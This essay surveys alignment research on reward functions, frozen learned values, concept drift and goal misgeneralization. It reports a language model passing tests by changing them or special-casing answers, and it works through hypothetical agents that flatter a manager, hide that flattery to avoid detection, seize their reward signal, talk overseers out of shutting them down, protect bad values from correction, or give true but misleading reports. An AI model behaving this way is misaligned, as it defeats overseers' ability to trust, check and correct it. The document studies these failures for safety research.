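Present-day AI provides a mild example. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected, or by changing the tests. Anthropic traced the behavior to reinforcement learning that had rewarded passing tests. Of the released models Turner had used, Turner found that this one cut corners the most, but counts such behavior as specification gaming rather than a desire for reward. The model had learned to do what the reward function scored. The case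 shows that reinforcement learning can correct a system towards the wrong thing, although the model isn't a brain-like agent and the case doesn't show that its gaming got worse as its fit to the reward improved.

A reward function can also become outdated when the world changes. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the migration no longer matches the plants' growth. The caribou's timing is a fixed behavior rather than a learned value. A learner with an outdated reward function might do worse than the caribou, because it would find ever better ways of pursuing the outdated goal.

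Byrnes concludes that a designer needs the reward function to correct the critic somewhat, but not too much. The critic starts out random, so without any correction the agent would want nothing sensible. He expects that perfect correction would lead the agent to seize its own reward signal, and he doesn't know how to reliably stop the correction between these extremes.

### Many opposing drives

Chen and Macosko suggest that the problem may be an overly simple reward function. Evolution gave animals what they call a "checks-and-balances system" of many opposing drives, whereas AI developers usually train a powerful learner first and then add a much cruder account of what people want. They offer this as a lesson for AI design but do not test it.

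Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, food stops being rewarding once the eater has had enough, and thirst also makes it less rewarding. An agent whose drives all worked like this would gain little from pursuing any one of them to an extreme. If the agent were instead rewarded for every smile it detected, with no upper limit, it would always have a reason to seek more smiles.

Opposing drives help less when none of them can detect the loophole. Suppose the engineers add a penalty of 5 whenever the manager catches the agent misleading them, which happens with 2% of flattering reports. The penalty comes one step later, like the smile, so it lowers the value of flattery by 0.9 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.09, from 0.882 to 0.792. Honest reports, at 0.81, are now better. But if the agent gets better at hiding its flattery and the manager catches only 0.5% of it, the expected penalty falls to about 0.02, the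 value of flattery rises to about 0.86, and the agent goes back to flattering the manager.

However many drives an agent has, it learns from their combined score and can exploit errors in that score. Byrnes similarly objects to proposals for reward functions with many adjustable settings, arguing that having a hundred to adjust doesn't help if every setting leads to a dangerous agent. He does think the balance between drives matters in people, since someone with an extreme amount or lack of one drive often has serious problems. He expects finding a good balance for an AI would take trial and error.

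People are also mixed evidence for the idea. They have all the opposing drives that Chen and Macosko admire, yet the same paper lists processed sugar, addictive substances and social media among the things that exploit them. Most people don't cheat an absent friend even when nobody would find out, but Byrnes credits this to compassion specifically rather than to a balance of drives. A drive like compassion would not weaken as the agent got better at hiding things, though its learned inputs could still change.

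## Freezing the learned values instead

One reason to freeze an agent's learned values instead of its reward function is that the agent chooses each plan by the values it has at that moment. If it has come to want something terrible, a good reward function may make it regret the result, but only after the harm is done. Another reason is that learning from reward leads an agent to the loopholes in its reward function. If the engineers stop that learning while the agent still prefers honest reports to flattery, rewards from the smile detector can't reverse that preference.

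*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses switching off one of the agent's two learning algorithms. Byrnes rules out stopping the one that learns facts, because the agent could then do nothing important. Stopping the one that updates desires seems "less crazy" to him. He accepts that this might make the agent somewhat less capable, since habits and other shortcuts depend on such updates. But an agent that plans ahead can often work out that a step is useful without coming to want it, and he thinks any new desires it did need could stay weak.

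### Writing a value into the critic

Byrnes's 2023 plan would go roughly like this:

1. Train the agent as if only its abilities mattered, until it has learned a concept such as "human flourishing".
2. Find that concept in its world model, for example with videos of people saying the words, and check the candidate.
3. Edit the critic so that the concept has a very high value, and set the value of everything else to zero or let it fade.
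4. Let credit assignment give some value back to useful steps, such as charging the battery.
5. Switch off further updates to the agent's desires, or limit them so that the value of flourishing can't fade and no other value can come close to it.

The agent must understand flourishing before it can escape or hide its thoughts. Byrnes hopes the understanding will come long before those abilities, and suggests keeping the agent in a closed environment or letting it only watch and predict at first. The fourth step is also risky because it creates values that compete with flourishing. Byrnes expects a means to end up less valued than the end it serves, but he admits that the agent might think about its life and decide it prefers the means.

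He chose flourishing over helpfulness partly because of what he calls the first-person problem. To record the pattern for "I am being sincerely helpful", engineers would have to catch the agent being sincerely helpful, but an agent that was only pretending would behave the same way. They could record the pattern for flourishing while the agent watches videos of other people flourishing.

Byrnes argues that the agent would not satisfy itself by coming to believe that everyone is already flourishing. He returns to his example of a person who loves the moon. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, this person would not tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and train themselves to believe it was the moon. They would judge that plan by their current values, and it does nothing for the real moon. A reader replied that people do something like this all the time. Someone who values "peace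 and harmony" among friends may really just be avoiding arguments, and will resist having this pointed out because, by their present standards, avoiding arguments counts as harmony. If an agent's concept of flourishing is already a substitute of this kind when its value is frozen, the agent will go on valuing the substitute.

### Retargeting a search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes a plan called "Just Retarget the Search". The plan assumes that a trained network contains a general search process that nobody wrote by hand, which takes in a goal and looks for ways to reach it. It also assumes that the network has a concept close to whatever its makers want it to aim at. Engineers would find both and connect the concept to the search process as its goal.

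The plan is attractive because engineers set the goal directly and don't have to hope that training produced the right one. They still have to choose it well. Wentworth would not want to try the plan on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects that engineers would have to redo the connection regularly during training, and that the target might break down if the AI couldn't handle changes in its own concepts.

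The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that there would be a search process to retarget. An efficient system can't consider every plan, so it relies on rules of thumb, which may work only for the goal it was trained on. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose knowledge of which positions win would be of little use if it were asked to have as many pawns as possible instead of winning. Wentworth replied that people constantly take on new goals. Within about two years, one man he knew had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and moderated online debates. Shah came to accept the design as plausible but still expected real systems to be more specialized. This dispute matters less for a brain-like agent, because its programmers would write the planning algorithm themselves and know where the critic was.

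In 2024, Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, grouped the two plans under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge". Herd compares them to teaching an alien what kindness is by reading its mind, waiting until it thinks of kindness, and saying "that!". If one showed the alien many examples instead, it might conclude that they are all about charity. Herd adds a third plan, in which developers give an agent built on a language model its goal in plain words. In all three, the agent first learns concepts by whatever method works best, and people then pick one as its goal. Herd thinks this is easier than building the same goal out of rewards, but concedes that a concept's meaning can change if any part of the network keeps learning.

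Both plans that edit a network require engineers to locate a concept and keep track of it through years of learning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts a language model represents partway through its computation, but this falls far short of tracking a concept as the network learns. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also reports that Anthropic's team has turned from fully explaining networks towards monitoring and investigating misbehavior.

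Wentworth, Herd and Byrnes have since diverged. Wentworth's yearly update, *The Plan* (2025), still ends with retargeting the search, although nearly all of the work it describes is about understanding concepts well enough to do that. Herd now favors agents that follow instructions, because people could then notice and correct changes in the agents' values, but admits that this would put competing people in charge of very powerful AIs. Byrnes has become more pessimistic, mainly because of what can happen to a concept after someone fixes its value.

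### Fixed weights and moving features

Suppose the agent's critic describes every kind of report by two learned features, and gives each feature a weight:

V = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂

The engineers freeze the weights at (1, 0), so only the first feature counts. The world model keeps learning, and after some retraining its two features swap places.

| Kind of report | Features before | Score before | Features after | Score after |
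|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 |
| Flattering | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 |

The agent now prefers flattery, even though the critic is unchanged, no reward has arrived, and the agent knows only what it knew before. LeCun's immutable cost module had the same weakness when a different latent variable came to represent the battery's charge. Frozen learned values are even more vulnerable, because they are always about learned concepts.

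An engineer who knows how the features moved can repair this. If a matrix A turns the old features into the new ones, the weights that preserve every verdict are

w′ = wA⁻¹

because multiplying by A and then by its inverse changes nothing. For a swap, the new weights are (0, 1), and honest reports score 0.8 again.

The engineer doesn't even need to know A if someone has kept a record of old verdicts. Honest reports should still score 0.8 and flattering ones 0.3, so the new weights must satisfy

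0.2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0.8

0.7w₁ + 0.3w₂ = 0.3

The only solution is again (0, 1). It would therefore be better to freeze the agent's verdicts on known cases and let the weights change than to freeze the weights. A real network would have millions of features and the changes would rarely be so neat, so the engineers would need a great many recorded cases. But as long as the new concepts contain the same distinctions as the old ones, the difficulty is only in keeping those records.

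### When one concept becomes two

But new knowledge often brings new distinctions. Suppose the agent has a single concept, "honest", with a weight of 1. The honest reports it has seen all contained only true sentences and left the manager with an accurate picture, and the dishonest ones all failed on both counts. Then the agent learns more about how people read, and replaces the concept with two others, "every sentence is true" and "the reader ends up with an accurate picture".

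The old verdicts only constrain the two new weights to add up to 1, so weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all fit them perfectly. Now the agent considers a report that uses carefully chosen true facts to mislead the manager. This report scores 1 with the first set of weights, as high as any honest report, but 0.5 with the second and 0 with the third. A longer record of old reports would not narrow down the weights, because the two concepts always occurred together in them.

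Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis in 2011. An ontology is an agent's inventory of what exists and what states things can be in. If an agent's goal refers to items in its ontology and the agent then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc looked for a mapping that makes the old and new models behave as similarly as possible, then used it to translate the old goal. That would deal with the swapped features. It would also give an answer for the misleading report, but perhaps a bad one. A manager who doesn't notice the trick reacts just as they would to an honest report, so a mapping based on behavior might well treat the two reports as the same.

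A related difficulty, which Wentworth named the pointers problem in 2020, arises between two minds. People's values are about things in their own world models, so an AI with a different world model has to work out what, if anything, those things correspond to in its own. Sometimes they correspond to nothing, as in Byrnes's example of a person who cares about ghosts. Engineers who write "human flourishing" into an agent face the pointers problem when they make the edit, because they have to match their concept to one of the agent's. They may face an ontological crisis at any time afterwards.

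Byrnes treats both as problems of concept extrapolation, which he calls the major danger of updating an agent's desires too little. In *Perils* he describes a concept as a loose bundle of associations, some of which may fit a new situation well and others badly. Suppose an agent values being helpful and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Talking this person out of their faith might help them, but they haven't asked for it and would be horrified by the idea. A human who was unsure would think about the case from several angles, notice how each one felt, and eventually reach a view, with their innate social reactions determining how much each consideration counted.

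An agent with a frozen critic has no such reactions to consult. Byrnes isn't sure what it would do. It might settle on a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also drop the confused concept and form new ones that start out neutral. In the reports example, both new weights would then be 0, and the agent would no longer care about honesty of either kind.

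He thinks people underestimate this danger because "human flourishing" partly just means "good". People judge whether a strange future would count as flourishing by imagining it and noticing whether they like it, so the concept seems to cover every case. The agent can only measure how closely the future resembles its learned pattern. It might, for instance, prevent people from changing themselves with new technology because the changed people matched its pattern for humans less well.

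The commenter who stressed the role of culture in morality replied that Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions it got from somewhere. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection. He says the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so cases that sound exotic may be familiar to a model trained on that text. But truly unfamiliar cases also exist, as today's world would have been to an ancient Egyptian. This seems right, but it also means that a widely read agent would have far more old verdicts to draw on than one that had only seen a manager's reports. It would meet fewer splits that those verdicts couldn't settle, and most of those would come from inventions and ideas that nobody had yet written about.

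Researchers disagree about how bad the failures would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect an agent that gradually goes wrong, makes philosophical mistakes or produces a future that is good but could have been much better. Byrnes leans towards the worse outcomes because he thinks many ordinary moral ideas are confused and will break down when better understood. He calls this a "vibe" without a crisp argument behind it.

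### Concepts that might survive new knowledge

Wentworth hopes that some concepts don't depend much on who uses them. *The Plan* uses the example of a gas in a box. Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about how they are moving grows. After a short time, an observer can use only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box to predict the gas. This is true even for a superintelligence, so an agent that had the concept of the gas's energy would have no reason to give it up as it learned more.

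Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to state in general terms what makes a concept stable in this way. They call the result a natural latent, and it has to meet two conditions. One is redundancy, meaning that one can recover the information from many separate parts of the system. For example, either half of the box is enough to estimate the energy of the gas. The other is that the information accounts for whatever the parts have in common:

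P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Here X₁ and X₂ are the two halves and Λ is the natural latent. An observer who knows Λ learns nothing more about one half by looking at the other.

Their 2025 paper on natural latents considers two agents that make the same predictions but use different internal variables, and proves that these conditions guarantee a translation from one agent's variables to the other's. A frozen value needs a similar translation each time the agent revises its world model. If "human flourishing" met the conditions, engineers could carry its value over without making arbitrary choices.

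Nobody has shown that it does. *The Plan* says the theory identifies which information matters but not how a network will represent it, and describes the study of that question as wide open. Few people are working on it. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, puts the number of full-time researchers on the whole agenda at one to ten.

A more basic concern, from a commenter on *The Plan*, is that concepts such as love, humor and perhaps consciousness may be natural for humans because of how human minds work, and an AI built differently might have little use for them. What people value might depend on the observer in a way that the energy of a gas doesn't. Byrnes adds that judging a new technology requires imagining the world after people have adopted it, and that world might have different natural concepts from this one.

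Another possibility is to replace rich concepts like flourishing with one precise enough that no discovery could make it ambiguous. Byrnes says it would have to stay precise in every future the agent could bring about. It would also have to be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and useful enough to help protect the world against other, more dangerous AIs. He knows of no concept that meets all three requirements.

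*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses some of the favorite candidates. One is corrigibility, which means roughly that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. An AI could technically comply by leaving the off switch alone while talking its supervisor out of ever wanting to press it. Ruling this out requires saying what separates manipulating people from advising them.

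Byrnes thinks people use the idea of free will to decide what counts as manipulation. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people say that the press came from Bob's will and not Ahmed's. But everyone's wishes have causes, including upbringing, friends and hunger. The better an agent gets at predicting people, the less use it will have for the idea that only some of their decisions start with them. A frozen value on "not manipulating people" would then refer to a distinction that the agent no longer makes. Byrnes considers requiring the AI to have no interest in what people end up wanting, but finds that this would exclude too much, because an AI that explains something difficult has to care whether its listener understands it, and what people understand affects what they want.

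Wentworth replied that a precise concept probably exists, even if nobody has found it. He argues that any general intelligence has to break problems into smaller ones, and that the parts of its mind working on these must not hijack one another. Someone drying a sweater for a party, for example, should not get so absorbed that they forget the party. Every general intelligence would therefore need some internal version of not manipulating. Byrnes doubts that the human mind has such separate parts. He thinks people keep the party in mind while they deal with the sweater, though Wentworth answered that they often don't. Wentworth also calls his own argument "frustratingly non-constructive". It suggests that the concept exists but doesn't identify it, so engineers still couldn't put a value on it.

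### Values that only looked right

In the cases so far, the agent started with the right value and lost it. A designer could also freeze a value that was wrong from the start but had never caused a mistake.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that its designers didn't intend. They trained agents on a video game that rewarded the player for reaching a coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. They were still good at jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies, but they had learned to pursue the end of the level instead of the coin.

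The arithmetic is the same as for the split concept. If the reward is 10, the training levels require only that the values of "coin" and "right-hand end" add up to 10, in any proportion. Unlike in that case, more training with the coin in other places would have moved the value to the coin, because this reward function scored the coin correctly wherever it was. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agents did much better. Byrnes therefore describes goal misgeneralization as the problem that arises when designers don't update an agent's desires, and specification gaming as the problem that arises when their updates make things worse.

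In another of Langosco's tasks, an agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues reported finding 11 channels, or groups of units, that tracked the cheese's location in a network trained on this task. By changing the activity in these channels, they could make the agent head for other places, though their control was only partial. This is a small working example of retargeting. The network represented its goal in several places at once, and it pursued different goals in different mazes. If an engineer had edited and frozen only one representation, the others might still have directed the agent's behavior.

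More recent work looks for the ambiguity during training. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of choosing training levels. One draws them at random, so levels where the intended goal and a similar-looking one call for different behavior may be very rare. The other looks for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the reward the agent got and the most it could have got. An agent that runs to the corner and misses the cheese has high regret, so this method keeps choosing levels where that happens. In simple grid worlds, it made agents less prone to goal misgeneralization, though it didn't always find the best possible behavior.

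A designer who planned to freeze an agent's values could use a method like this first. But it finds only the ambiguities that occur in levels someone can generate, and it relies on the reward function to score those levels correctly. It would not have helped the agent that writes reports, because the manager still smiles at a misleading report if he doesn't notice that it is misleading.

### When to stop

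The simplest rule for freezing is early stopping, in which the designers switch off all updates to the agent's desires after a set amount of training. The idea comes from ordinary machine learning, where a model usually learns the general pattern in its data before the accidental details, so stopping before it learns those details gives a better model. If an agent similarly learned what its designers meant before it learned the loopholes, they could freeze its desires between the two. In 2020 Wentworth sketched a hopeful picture of this kind, in which human values are simpler to learn than the details of how people collected the training data.

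Byrnes rejects early stopping because he sees no reason to expect the intended value to be the simpler one. Being honest and seeming honest both require the agent to work out what others believe. He expects the agent to learn to seem honest first, so there would be no good moment to stop. Other standard remedies for overfitting, such as adding noise or keeping a network's weights small, rely on the same assumption about simplicity.

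Early stopping also makes the agent harder to predict. If an agent has learned to maximize its reward, people can at least read the reward function and ask which outcomes it would score highly. An agent whose learning stopped halfway has whatever desires it picked up first, which may depend on the order of its lessons or even on its random starting settings. Byrnes considers this a lesser problem than concept extrapolation.

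Developers of language models already use a different kind of limit. While a model learns from human feedback, they penalize it for behaving too differently from how it behaved before, since their measure of good behavior is reliable only for familiar kinds of behavior. Byrnes thinks this would not suit a brain-like agent because it restrains behavior, not desires, and a desire may not show in behavior for years, as with someone who has always wanted to visit Paris and never gone. He also expects a useful agent to invent strategies that nobody has seen before, which the penalty would prevent.

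He therefore prefers to block some updates and allow others. The last step of his 2023 plan is one example, with the value of flourishing fixed and all other values capped well below it. How well a cap works depends on what the agent is paying attention to. On Byrnes's own model, the value of a thought is a weighted sum of the values of its parts. Suppose the value of flourishing is 10 and no other value may exceed 1. The agent considers a plan that is attractive in many small ways, with an average value of 0.9, but slightly harms some people, and gives the harm only 5% of its attention:

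0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.855 − 0.5 = 0.355

The plan still has a positive value. If the harm got 10% of the agent's attention, its value would be −0.19 and the agent would drop the plan. So the cap protects flourishing only if the agent keeps noticing when flourishing is at stake, and what it notices depends on parts of its mind that are still learning.

Some limits depend on circumstances, as in Byrnes's proposal that people update their social reactions only when another person is physically present. An agent might also set its own limits. If it already had good values, it could avoid experiences that would spoil them, or build itself a way to pause each change to its desires, inspect it and undo it. It could then apply its full intelligence to each change, which is impossible with a rule written in advance. But it would judge changes by its present values, so an agent with bad values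 would protect them just as carefully.

None of these limits sets the weights for concepts the agent didn't have before. Even an agent that strongly wants to stay honest has to decide what honesty means once the concept has split into "every sentence is true" and "the reader ends up with an accurate picture". Its designers could let it learn from reward in just these cases, while keeping the sum of the two new weights at 1. Suppose it then sends the manager a report that is true but misleading, the manager doesn't notice, and the smile detector gives a reward of 1. This moves the weight for "every sentence is true" towards 1 and the other weight towards 0. The agent's old verdicts are all intact, but a loophole in the reward function has determined how they extend to new cases.

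The designers could instead settle each split themselves, which is close to what Herd now favors. But they would have to rely on the agent to notice that a concept had split and to describe the choice fairly, and an agent that cared only that its statements were true could give an accurate but misleading description.
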